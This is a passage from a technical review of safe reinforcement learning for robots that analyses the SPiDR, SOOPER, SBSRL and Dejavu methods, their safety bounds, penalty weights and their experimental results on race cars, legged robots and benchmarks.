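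|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Motor gear | Pole length |
| Two-legged walker | Motor gear | Torso length |
| Four-legged runner | Lift and extension gears | Torso density, friction, yaw gear |
| Humanoid walker | Hip gears | Friction, knee gear |
| Driving to a goal past hazards | Motor gears | Mass, damping |
| Race car | Throttle | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

In tests by As and colleagues, SPiDR stayed within budget in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization and training in a single fixed simulator exceeded it in all six. On the first four tasks, SPiDR's balance of return and cost was similar to that of RAMU, a robust method that evaluates outcomes around one simulator pessimistically. On the race car, SPiDR was the only method to stay within budget, and its return was competitive with the best achievable in the test environment.

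These results suggest that a penalty for uncertainty about one property can also guard against errors in others. A walker that is close to falling is sensitive to both motor strength and torso length, so a policy that avoids such states is safer against errors in either. A loose strap has no such connection to motor strength.

More varied simulators alone did not have the same effect. On the race car, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and domain randomization still exceeded the budget. The wider range adds both slow and fast cars, so the average cost may not rise much, and none of the added cars has realistic tyres.

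They also compared the average penalty with the actual difference between test and training costs. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, though only slightly in the humanoid task. This shows that λυ was large enough in total for the policies SPiDR had learned, but υ may still have been too small in some states, or may be too small for a policy that visits other states.

As and colleagues varied n, the number of simulators per step, from 1 to 128 on three tasks, and eight were enough to keep costs within budget on all three. More simulators made little difference to the return, and using up to 32 added little training time on a graphics card that runs them in parallel. SPiDR also worked when the policy saw only camera images of the cart and pole. In that test, SPiDR calculated disagreement from the simulator's exact positions and speeds, and training took 33 minutes instead of 30.

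*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), a later paper that introduces a competing method called Dejavu, reports that SPiDR stayed safe in every environment of its benchmark but earned less reward than Dejavu. This is useful support for SPiDR's safety because it comes from a paper proposing a rival method.

### Choosing the penalty weight

In practice, the designer records υ during training to find its typical size, then picks a range of λ for which the penalty is about as large as an ordinary cost. The designer then tries the largest of these values on the real robot and lowers it step by step until the real cost is close to the budget.

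The starting range is deliberately strict. If the largest per-step cost is 1 and a policy's penalty also averages 1, its penalized cost is at least 100 at γ = 0.99. To meet a budget of 10, a policy has to visit states and take actions where υ is less than a tenth of its typical value.

λ has no standard value, because υ depends on the units and number of the state's coordinates. On the race car, a value of 45 was enough to meet the constraint, while the values for the four-legged robot were around 0.1 or less. In simulation, As and colleagues tested values up to 0.95 for a cart that balances a pole, with several ranges of motor strength. A value of 0.6 kept the cost within budget for all of the ranges but lowered the return.

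In the SPiDR paper, As and colleagues describe the algorithm as safe "zero-shot", meaning from the first real run, and treat the later adjustment of λ as a way to improve performance. The first run is safe if the initial λ is large enough, which they leave to the designer's knowledge of the simulator. Lowering λ afterwards uses up the safety margin. Once the real cost reaches the budget, the evidence that the policy is safe comes from measurements on the robot rather than from the lemma.

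Real data can also narrow the range of simulators. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives the policy an estimate of which environment it is in and bounds the real cost by d + L_c ε(N), where ε(N) is the expected error of that estimate after N real samples and L_c is the sensitivity of total cost to that error. The slack, L_c ε(N), disappears as the estimate becomes exact. The bound doesn't account for hazards that the description of the environment can't express.

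### Trials on a race car and a four-legged robot

The race car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. Hitting one incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions had higher costs, and each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. The other robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outer part of its range, where the legs can strike each other.

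As and colleagues trained every policy entirely in simulation, with five random seeds. On the real car and the real Go1, SPiDR stayed within the cost budget. Domain randomization had also done so in simulation, but its cost on the real robots was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the car and 26.1 times SPiDR's on the Go1. SPiDR's penalty did not make the robots noticeably worse at their tasks. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of return when moved from simulation to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more return than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. Repeating the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm gave the same safety result.

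Domain randomization is SPiDR with λ = 0, so this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty and is good evidence that penalizing disagreement made these policies safer on these robots. The comparison with RAMU is less informative. On the Go1, SPiDR never fell, while RAMU followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU had trained without domain randomization, which As and colleagues suspect caused the falls.

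A comparison with budget tightening is also hard to interpret. On the real car, lowering the simulated budget to 7.5 or even to 0 reduced the cost but didn't bring it within the limit. With a budget of 0, however, the learning algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation, so the failure may be due more to the algorithm than to tightening.

The trials don't test the lemma's bound, because the theorem doesn't apply to either task. The cost jumps when a car touches an obstacle in one task and when a joint crosses its limit in the other. The future cost includes the present step's cost, so it jumps too, and no finite L_C exists. The correct penalty would therefore be infinite wherever the simulators were even slightly wrong. SPiDR takes from the lemma the idea of applying a larger penalty where the model may be wrong, but the penalties that worked were finite and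 were found by trial and error.

The experiments also include too few trials to rule out rare accidents. Each policy ran five times on the car and ten times on the Go1, which is enough to reveal a cost many times over budget, as with domain randomization. But a policy that takes the corridor and gets wedged on 15% of runs has a 20% chance of completing ten trials without getting wedged, and its average measured cost would then be zero.

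## Staying safe while learning: the SOOPER and SBSRL algorithms

A robot that learns while operating has to stay within its budget from the first episodes, when it knows least about its surroundings. E4 guarantees this in theory, but only with finitely many states and after more visits than any robot could make. SOOPER and SBSRL, both from 2026, aim for the same guarantee with continuous positions and speeds. Their predecessor, ActSafe (2025), first explores without regard to reward, while keeping to the constraint under a pessimistic model, and only later starts to collect reward. Yarden As and Andreas Krause worked on all three. SOOPER and SBSRL both use a simulation lemma for systems with Gaussian noise to convert model error into cost error.

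### How noise softens a prediction error

Suppose the real next state is f(s,a) + ω, where f is an unknown function and ω is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The model predicts f̂(s,a) and adds the same noise. The real and modelled next states then follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are a distance ε apart. Without noise, the total variation (TV) distance would be 1 for any ε above zero. With noise the curves overlap, and

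TV = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1 ≤ 0.4 ε/σ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the prediction is off by a tenth of the noise, TV is 0.04. If it is off by as much as the noise, TV is 0.38.

Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, proved a related inequality while studying how to control an unknown system. For any non-negative function of the next state, the real and modelled averages differ by at most

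min(ε/σ, 1) × (root mean square of the function)

with the root mean square taken under whichever distribution makes it larger. Applied to future cost, which is at most 100, this limits the harm from one wrong prediction to 100 × min(ε/σ, 1). For small errors that is 2.5 times the limit from the exact overlap. But the root mean square can be far below 100. If the next state leads to a future cost of 100 one time in a hundred and to no cost otherwise, it is only 10.

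Inserting the limit of 100 into the exact formula for the gap gives the simulation lemma:

Δ = γ/(1−γ)² × (average of min(ε/σ, 1))

At γ = 0.99 the factor is again 9,900. The average can be taken over either the real or the model occupancy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* contains a proof for runs of fixed length.

This slack has no growth factor K, whereas the smoothness-based bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. With noise, the real robot and its simulated twin can land on exactly the same spot at most steps, so there is no distance between them to grow. The lemma counts the full future cost only for the small share of cases in which they separate.

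The cost doesn't have to vary smoothly either. Suppose the robot aims for a spot beside the corridor's door frame with 1 cm of noise, and the model's prediction is off by 1 mm. The chance of getting wedged changes by at most four percentage points, and the expected cost by about 4, however abruptly the outcome changes at the frame. The smoothness-based bound would require predictions accurate to 0.01 mm to keep the error in expected cost within a budget of 10.

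The requirement is just as strict here if such errors can occur at every step. With a slack of 10, the average error can be at most a thousandth of the noise, or 0.01 mm if the noise is 1 cm. For costs that change by at most 1 per metre, the smoothness-based bound allows larger errors than this at K = 1.01, but only far smaller ones at K = 1.05. The Gaussian lemma is therefore better when nearby runs separate quickly or costs jump.

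The guarantee gets worse as the robot gets more precise. If the noise falls from 1 cm to 0.1 mm, a prediction error of 0.1 mm reaches the cap of 1, and the slack is 9,900. This matters less if the model learns from the robot's own data, because less noise also makes those data more accurate. In a bound by Kakade and colleagues on the total loss during learning, the noise level appears only inside a logarithm. But less noise doesn't reduce the error of a physics simulator that has the wrong friction.

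*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also relies on the noise being Gaussian. For a wider class of noise distributions, it would need smoothness assumptions, and the amount of data required would again grow exponentially with the horizon. Gaussian noise doesn't describe the effect of the packing strap in the loading bay. The robot drives on 4,999 times out of 5,000 and stops dead the other time, so its positions don't scatter in a bell curve around one predicted position. No choice of f describes this robot unless its state includes where the strap is lying.

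### A safe policy on standby

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts from a prior policy that the designer trusts to be safe but that may earn little reward. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. SOOPER lets the robot try a policy that may earn more reward, and switches to the prior policy before the budget runs out, much as E4 switches to its escape policy.

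The switching rule requires an upper bound on the cost the prior policy could still incur. After every episode, the algorithm updates a model that predicts the next state and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate, which is large where data are scarce. The set of plausible models contains every function that stays within β standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. This set is calibrated if, with probability at least 1−δ, it contains the true f in every episode.

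The pessimistic cost value is the prior policy's highest expected future cost under any model in this set. Searching the whole set is intractable, so SOOPER simulates the prior policy in the central model and adds a penalty λw(s,a) to the cost of each step, where w combines the standard deviations of all coordinates. By the Gaussian-noise lemma, the result is at least as high as the worst case if

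λ = C̄ × γ/(1−γ) × (1+√d_S) β/σ

Here d_S is the number of state dimensions, and C̄ is the largest per-step cost or a constant from the statistical model, whichever is larger. The fraction γ/(1−γ) is the largest future cost after one wrong step, and the rest of the expression bounds the prediction error relative to the noise.

Let Q(s,a) be the penalized cost of taking action a in state s and following the prior policy from then on. Before each step t, SOOPER checks whether

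c₀ + γc₁ + … + γ^(t−1) c_(t−1) + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d

If so, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the prior policy, and in the safety proof it stays with that policy until the run ends.

In the two-route example without the strap, the prior policy could be to work in the back hallway at a cost of 2. Suppose the penalty raises this to 3. The robot starts in the loading bay, where it earns more, and must keep 3 units of its budget of 10 in reserve. By step 100 the discounted reserve has shrunk to 1.1. If costs arrive at their average rate, the robot leaves the bay after about 150 steps and earns a return of about 81 over the whole run. The best policy for this budget earns 82, so the penalty lowers the robot's return by about one unit.

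Because the rule counts costs the robot has actually incurred, it also restrains single runs, which a budget on the average cost doesn't. A robot pressed against a wall would reach the limit and hand over to the prior policy, which might back away. This only works if the prior policy can recover, which it can't if the robot is firmly stuck.

The robot's ambitious policy learns in the model, where it may break the constraint. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would trigger a switch to the prior policy, and the ambitious policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard learning algorithms can solve. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration. In tests on a cart with a pole and on a simulated race car, costs remained high when simulated runs did not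 end this way, because the policy was not trained to avoid triggering the switch.

SOOPER's second theorem concerns regret, the total return lost during training compared with always using the best policy. Over N episodes, regret grows roughly as √N, multiplied by a factor that depends on how complex the dynamics are. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero if this factor grows slowly enough. ActSafe has no such guarantee, because it may collect very little reward while it explores.

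### A penalty of 8,200

With ten state dimensions, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and C̄ = 1, the formula gives

λ = 99 × 4.16 × 2/0.1 ≈ 8,200

The discount weights on the penalties sum to 100, so even a prior policy with no cost passes the test at a budget of 10 only if w averages less than about 0.000012, roughly an 8,000th of the noise. If the model learned nothing from neighbouring states, reaching this accuracy would take about 700 million observations of the same state and action, or over four months at 60 steps per second. A statistical model does learn from neighbouring states, so a robot would need fewer observations of each state and action, but the scale is still discouraging.

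A β of 2 is also optimistically low. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a standard formula that makes β at least 3.5 for ten dimensions and 95% confidence, however simple the dynamics are. β also rises as data come in. But that paper's version of the lemma doesn't have the factor 1+√d_S, and removing it would lower λ from 8,200 to about 2,000.

The text of *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* does not give the numerical value of λ used in the experiments, but it was almost certainly not the theoretical one. The practical version of SOOPER replaces the statistical model with an ensemble of neural networks, and w with the spread of their predictions. Timor and colleagues' networks still had a typical next-state error of about 0.3 after 200,000 recorded steps. If w were that large, a λ of 8,200 would add about 2,500 to the cost of every step, and the robot would never leave its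 prior policy. In the experiments, the robot did leave the prior policy and relied on it less as training went on. The paper also compares several values of λ on the cart with the pole. Larger values kept the cost within budget more reliably, but smaller ones earned more return. In practice, λ is a setting to tune, as it is in CAP and SPiDR.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The main test covered five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. The prior policies came from training with SPiDR in simulators with altered physics, and training then continued in simulators with the correct physics. Each estimate of a policy's cost used 128 runs, and each experiment used five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it also earned about as much reward as any other method that met the constraint, or more.

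SOOPER next learned on a real race car, with the same task as in the SPiDR trials and again with five seeds. The prior policy came from a simple physics simulator. By the end of training, SOOPER's return was about twice that of the prior policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. A second trial began with a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving and also stayed within the limit.

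Another simulated test deliberately violated the assumption of Gaussian noise. The developers added uniform noise to the actions, up to a quarter of the largest possible command, although the prior policies had trained without it. SOOPER still met every constraint, which the developers attribute to sufficiently cautious prior policies. This is good evidence that the practical algorithm doesn't depend on exactly Gaussian noise, but its λ doesn't come from the Gaussian formula anyway. The added noise also disturbs every step, so a few runs are enough to reveal its effect, but they aren't enough to reveal a hazard of 1 in 5,000.

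### One constraint for every sampled model

SBSRL, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draws M complete models at random and requires the policy to stay within a tightened budget in each, without using a penalty. This is stricter than domain randomization, which limits only the average cost over the models, and easier than Sun and colleagues' method, which searches a whole set of models for the worst one.

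The theory uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown dynamics as a random function. Its kernel determines how similar the function's values are at nearby points. SBSRL draws M functions from this process before training and, after every episode, clips each one to the range still consistent with the data. If the true dynamics lie within that range, clipping either brings a function closer to them or leaves it unchanged.

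If at least one of the M functions is within ζ of the truth in every coordinate, the Gaussian-noise lemma does the rest. For runs of T steps, that function's cost differs from the real cost by at most

Δ_ζ = ζ √d_S T² C_max/σ

where C_max is the largest per-step cost. SBSRL therefore requires a cost of at most d − Δ_ζ in every sampled model. It can't tell which function is the close one, but the close one is among those that the policy has to satisfy.

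SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. The total uncertainty of the states a policy visits must exceed a threshold, so the robot explores only when it would learn too little from the policy with the highest return. Training ends once no safe policy can meet the threshold, which means that the remaining uncertainty is small for all of them. The final policy is then close to the best that the robot could reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of policies that all stay under the budget by some margin. SBSRL may never find a better safe policy if every path to it leads through unsafe ones.

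### Trillions of models in theory, thirty in practice

To have a close function among the samples with probability 1−δ, SBSRL needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d_S (B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

B is an upper limit on the kernel norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the initial model. This norm measures how complex the difference is. A random function stays within ζ of zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ζ)), so a larger φ(ζ) means this happens less often.

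If that probability is 10%, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, then M is 813 with two state dimensions and about 4.4 trillion with ten. M grows this much because one function has to be close in every coordinate at once.

But a probability of 10% is far too optimistic. In the easiest case, the state has one dimension and the model is wrong only by one unknown constant, drawn from a standard normal distribution. For 100 steps, σ = 0.1 and a tightening of 1, ζ has to be 0.00001, and M is about 620,000. With ten such constants, one for each of ten dimensions, M rises to about 4 × 10⁵⁸.

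The SBSRL paper calls its formula a conservative, worst-case bound and states that significantly fewer samples are enough in practice. Its experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. In the one-constant example, the formula with M = 30 guarantees only a function within about 0.2 of the truth. The constraint would then have to be tightened by almost 20,000, although a run of 100 steps can cost at most 100, so the theorem can't explain why 30 samples work.

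A simpler argument explains part of it. If the real system were drawn at random from the same distribution as the models, a policy fixed in advance would have at most a 1 in 31 chance of having a higher constraint cost in reality than in all 30 models. With five models, the limit would be 1 in 6. But the optimizer chooses its policy after seeing the samples and can exploit whatever they have in common, so these figures understate the risk for the policy it finds. SBSRL's theorem avoids this problem because it covers every policy and treats the true system as fixed.

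| System | Models M | Budget | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum, Gaussian process | 30 | 6 | within budget in every episode |
| Simulated cart and pole, Gaussian process | 30 | 1.5 | within budget in every episode |
| Real race car, neural networks | 5 | 15 | within budget over 75 episodes |

The two simulated tests used five seeds each and the real car three. On both simulated tasks, a version that enforced the constraint only in the average model exceeded the budget, which shows that the sampled models matter. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than ActSafe. The main simulated results come from a shortcut that draws fresh randomness at every step instead of following one complete function, and the theory doesn't cover this shortcut. In a separate comparison, the version closest to the theory also had no violations. Averaged over the seeds, a third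 version, which drew new functions after each episode, exceeded the cart's budget of 1.5 by at most about 0.03.

On the real car, the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the obstacles. SBSRL first learned from 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving, then improved on its starting policy. The version that used only the average model had higher costs.

The neural-network version of SBSRL also ran on five simulated benchmarks, 25 times on each. It stayed within budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER, which started from the same recorded data. The SBSRL paper describes this version as a heuristic without the guarantees of the Gaussian-process theory. With more than five networks, the cart stayed further below its budget and earned slightly less reward.

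### Which assumptions a designer can check

Both safety theorems need something to be true before the first episode.

| Assumption | SOOPER | SBSRL | Can a designer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, with known σ | Gaussian, with known σ | Partly, but rare events escape the test |
| Kernel norm | At most a known B | At most a known B | Data can refute B but not confirm it |
| Safe starting policy | The designer supplies one that is safe in every initially plausible model | At least one exists, with room to spare in every initially plausible model | In reality by trials, for the starting states tested |

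An engineer can check the noise by repeating the same action from the same state and plotting where the robot ends up. A few hundred repetitions will show the width of the curve and any obvious lopsidedness. They will probably not include an event that happens once in 5,000 steps, and such events are most likely to break the guarantee.

The kernel norm is harder to check because it depends on the function everywhere, including between the measured points. If every function consistent with the data has a norm above B, then B is too small, but no finite amount of data can rule out a sharp change somewhere the robot hasn't visited. With the usual smooth kernels, a function with a jump has an infinite norm, so no finite B is large enough for a robot that rolls freely at one position and stops abruptly just beyond it. The model's calibration depends on this bound on the norm. Comparing the model's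 predicted uncertainty with its actual errors on new data can reveal poor calibration, but only where there are data.

The starting policy is the easiest of the three to test, because the engineer can run it. If costs per run lie between 0 and 100 and the measured average is 5, about 600 runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the expected cost is below 10. This calculation needs no kernel or assumption about the noise. But it only covers runs that start like the tested ones, and SOOPER may switch to the starting policy in any state that a more exploratory policy reaches.

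## Certifying a policy without bounding model error: the Dejavu test

Testing a policy directly means running it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess avoid this in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. Their method, Dejavu, trains a candidate policy in a simulator and tests it on recorded real runs of a safe baseline policy already in use. The robot runs the candidate only after it passes. Any training method, including SPiDR, can supply candidates, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's error.

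### Reweighting recorded runs

The test uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline does. Suppose the delivery robot chooses between a narrow aisle and a wide lane at each of two steps. The baseline takes the aisle 20% of the time and the candidate 40%. An aisle step has a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2, and a lane step has a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

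Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each cost by the weights of all actions up to that point. The table assumes the robot touches a shelf on every aisle step and touches nothing in the lane.

| Actions | Frequency under the baseline | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle, aisle | 0.04 | 2 + 0.99 × 2 × 2 = 5.96 |
| Aisle, lane | 0.16 | 2 |
| Lane, aisle | 0.16 | 0.99 × 0.75 × 2 = 1.485 |
| Lane, lane | 0.64 | 0 |

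The average weighted cost is 0.796, which is exactly the candidate's expected cost, 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.40.

The calculation uses the action probabilities of both policies, which the designer knows, but no transition probabilities. Transition probabilities are the same for both policies in the same building, so they cancel when a run's probability under one policy is divided by its probability under the other. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. If the real aisle contains a hazard that the simulator lacks, the runs were recorded with that hazard present.

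Ordinary importance sampling multiplies a run's total cost by the weights of all its actions, including those taken after a cost arose. In this example its variance is 2.6, compared with 1.8 for the per-decision form. The per-decision form isn't always better, though. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step problem where its variance is twice that of the ordinary form.

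### Betting that the candidate is safe

The average over a limited number of runs can be too low by chance, so Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound. For this it needs a limit on the weighted cost of a single run. If the product of weights never exceeds a cap ρ_max and per-step costs are at most 1, the weighted cost of a run of H steps lies between 0 and

w = ρ_max × (1 − γ^H)/(1−γ)

For a cap of 10, γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, this width is 1,000, a hundred times the budget of 10. Costs after step H can add up to γ^H/(1−γ), so the test adds this term to its bound. The term is only 0.004 for 1,000 steps, but it exceeds the budget if the recorded runs stop before about step 230.

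The confidence bound comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). A hypothetical statistician starts with one unit of money and, before each run, bets that the run's weighted cost will be below the budget. If the candidate's expected cost equals the budget, the bets are fair, and the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the expected cost is higher, the bets lose money on average. Reaching 1/α is therefore good evidence that the candidate is within budget.

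After a run with weighted cost X, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ(d/w − X/w)

The stake λ may depend only on earlier runs. Dejavu limits it to 0.505 in this setting, so a run without contact multiplies the money by 1.005, and a run with the largest possible weighted cost halves it. Dejavu's first test has α = 0.01875, so passing it requires about 53 units of money. Even a candidate that never makes contact needs about 790 runs to reach that amount.

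Repeating the same game with other possible expected costs in place of d gives the upper bound U, the largest expected cost that the bets haven't ruled out. The candidate passes if U plus the allowance for later costs is at most d. The designer can check after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes, because the limit of α covers the whole game. A standard confidence interval holds only for a number of runs fixed in advance, because each extra check is another chance for it to be wrong.

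### Simulator error as a demand for real data

Tangri and Calliess also bound how many runs the test needs. Let s be the candidate's margin, the budget minus its expected weighted cost and the allowance for later costs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the weighted cost, and G the width w minus the budget plus the same allowance. The expected number of runs is at least

2 ln(1/α) × max((1 + σ²/s²)/κ, G/s), where κ = (w + G)/(2G)

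With the best fixed stake, it is at most

4 (ln(1/α) + ln κ) × max(1 + σ²/s², G/s)

Dejavu can't use that stake, because computing it requires s and σ, which are unknown, so only the lower bound applies to the actual test. The next table gives the part of the lower bound that depends on G/s, for the first test and a budget of 10. A high variance would raise these numbers.

| Weight cap | Width w | Runs if the candidate costs 2 | Runs if it costs 5 | Runs if it costs 9 |
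|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 272 | 260 | 420 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,600 | 7,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 15,900 | 79,000 |

Simulator error matters here because it can reduce the margin. If the candidate met a budget d̂ in the simulator, the simulation lemma gives

s ≥ (d − d̂) − 9,900 ε_T − 100 ε₀ − (allowance for later costs)

where ε_T is the simulator's average total variation (TV) error over the states the candidate visits there, and ε₀ is the TV error in the starting state. A designer who trains with d̂ = 5 and has ε_T = 0.0004 can count on a margin of about 1. With ε_T = 0.001, the lemma promises no margin at all, but the candidate may still be safe and pass. A poor simulator thus wastes real runs on candidates that fail, without raising the permitted chance of deploying an unsafe one.

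A model could also reduce the variance. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines a model's predictions with importance sampling. In its experiments, the combined method accepted policies further from the baseline than importance sampling alone did. Tangri and Calliess decided against the combined method because it triples the width of the statistic. *PERRY* (2025) builds confidence intervals from both real and synthetic data.

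### What the weight cap can hide

The horizon affects the test through the products of weights. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the candidate chooses one of them 55% of the time, so each weight is 1.1 or 0.9. The product's average stays at 1, but its average square grows by 1% per step, to 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon under mild conditions, while the per-decision form can reduce the growth to polynomial in some cases.

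Dejavu's theorem assumes that the product of the per-step weights never exceeds the cap. If the two policies can differ at all 1,000 steps, a cap of 10 allows a weight of at most 1.0023 per step, so the candidate could raise an action's probability from 50% to only 50.1%. If the baseline's cost is 5, Fan and Ramadge's bound allows a change almost half as large without any test.

In practice, Dejavu allows larger changes and clips any product above the cap. Training also penalizes differences from the baseline, which keeps most products small. But clipping lowers the weighted cost, so the upper bound can be too low.

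In the two-route example, the baseline works in the loading bay on 5% of runs and the candidate on 80%, so a run in the bay has a weight of 16 (the coverage ratio from the discussion of MBPO). With the packing strap, the candidate's real cost is 11.4, but capping the weight at 10 reduces its average weighted cost to 0.05 × 10 × 13.7 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.3. The test would then probably pass the unsafe candidate after several thousand runs, and more data would make this more likely. With a cap of 16, the estimate is correct.

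This approach comes from work on returns, where clipping is harmless. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes a lower bound on a policy's return, so any error from clipping is on the cautious side. Clipping also makes the bound far more useful. In a 20-step task with returns between 0 and 1, the largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, but the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316. A standard inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, while the paper's clipped version gave 0.154.

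A designer could make clipping safe for costs by computing a lower bound on the discounted number of contact-free steps and subtracting it from 100. Any weight lost to clipping would then count as contact. With a cap of 10, this would add about 3 to the estimated cost of the candidate that chooses one action 55% of the time. That is a large part of the budget, but this candidate changes one action in 20, far more than the bounds based on policy differences allow.

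The baseline must also choose its actions at random, because a deterministic baseline provides no evidence about any action it doesn't take.

### Other assumptions in place of model accuracy

The candidate must not depend on the runs that test it, or it could be fitted to their chance features. An engineer therefore can't use these runs to correct the simulator until a new baseline is in service and new recordings have begun. The engineer also can't use the results of earlier tests on the same runs. For example, if a candidate fails and the engineer trains the next one with a stricter simulated budget in response, the new candidate depends on those runs. The engineer can avoid this problem by listing the simulated budgets before recording any runs.

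The first baseline must be safe. The designer can establish this by running it and applying the same betting method without weights. Finally, the recorded runs must be independent, with the same distribution of starting states and the same transition probabilities as future runs. If staff move the crates in the loading bay, old recordings no longer match it. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems change over time or operate without resets.

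### Sharing the risk among unlimited tests

A robot used for a long time may need many new policies, and every test has some chance of passing an unsafe one. If each test is allowed a 5% chance, the limits add up to 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu instead sets one limit for all future tests combined, which is 7.5% in the experiments. Tests against the first baseline receive half of this total, those against the second receive a sixth, and those against the third receive a twelfth. The shares follow the formula 1/((k+1)(k+2)), starting at k = 0, and add up to 1.

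The first candidate gets half of the first share, or 1.875%. Dejavu reserves the other half for further candidates because, if the first one fails, it tests them on the same runs and collects more runs only if necessary. These levels are all fixed before recording starts.

When a candidate passes, its level carries over to the first test of the next baseline. This extends the online fallback procedure in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019). If the candidate was safe, its test can't have caused an unsafe deployment, so its share of the risk can be reused. If it was unsafe, the failure has already happened, and the guarantee limits only the chance of at least one failure.

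Tian and Ramdas found that this recycling usually helps little unless the successes come early. In the best case for Dejavu, every test passes, and the fiftieth test has a level of 4.7% instead of 0.003%. The number of runs needed depends on the logarithm of the level, so it falls by a factor of about 3.4.

### Earlier tests of this kind

The idea of deploying a policy only after it passes a statistical test on another policy's data is older than the Dejavu test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the recorded runs to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the version with an exact guarantee improved the policy after 900 runs, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. Approximate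 versions needed as few as 50 runs, but their error rate can exceed the stated limit.

The method, known as HCPI, also has an iterative version, whose guarantee applies to each test separately. The original paper bounded the chance of at least one unsafe policy in k tests by 2δ, where δ is the limit for a single test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. Error rates in the experiments were below 0.6%, far under the permitted 5%.

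HCPI can be too cautious to be useful. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) ran it for comparison at confidence levels of 10% and even zero. Later work applied similar tests to constraints. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) describes a version that divides the permitted failure probability among several objectives, and *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Student's t-test to compute an approximate upper bound on a safety measure. Dejavu also allows stopping at any time and sets a single limit for all deployments.

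### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks. For each task, they used a deliberately optimistic simulator for training and another simulator as a stand-in for reality. The agent incurs a cost for running too fast in HalfCheetah, for entering hazard areas or touching walls in PointGoal, and for stepping on icy tiles in IcyLake. Compared with the training simulator, the stand-in for reality had robots with stronger motors in HalfCheetah and PointGoal, and moves in IcyLake succeeded less often. Each experiment used 20 random seeds.

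| | HalfCheetah | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Real steps per seed, Dejavu | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Real steps per seed, HCPI | 9.86 million | 9.86 million | 0.98 million |
| Average weight remaining after clipping | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Cost that clipping could hide, if the loss is even | 20 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Cost that clipping could hide, if the loss grows steadily | 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

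Dejavu kept the share of seeds with an unsafe deployment within its overall limit of 10% on all three tasks. That limit includes 2.5% for an unsafe first policy. Tangri and Calliess plot these shares but don't list counts of false promotions. The limit allows two unsafe seeds out of 20, and even zero out of 20 would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 14%.

The weights show that the cap was exceeded on every task, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The last two rows of the table are worst cases calculated from the average remaining weight. The last row is more realistic, because the products spread out as a run goes on. Even in that row, clipping could hide most of the budget on HalfCheetah and IcyLake. The good safety record is therefore better evidence for the practical method than for its formal guarantee.

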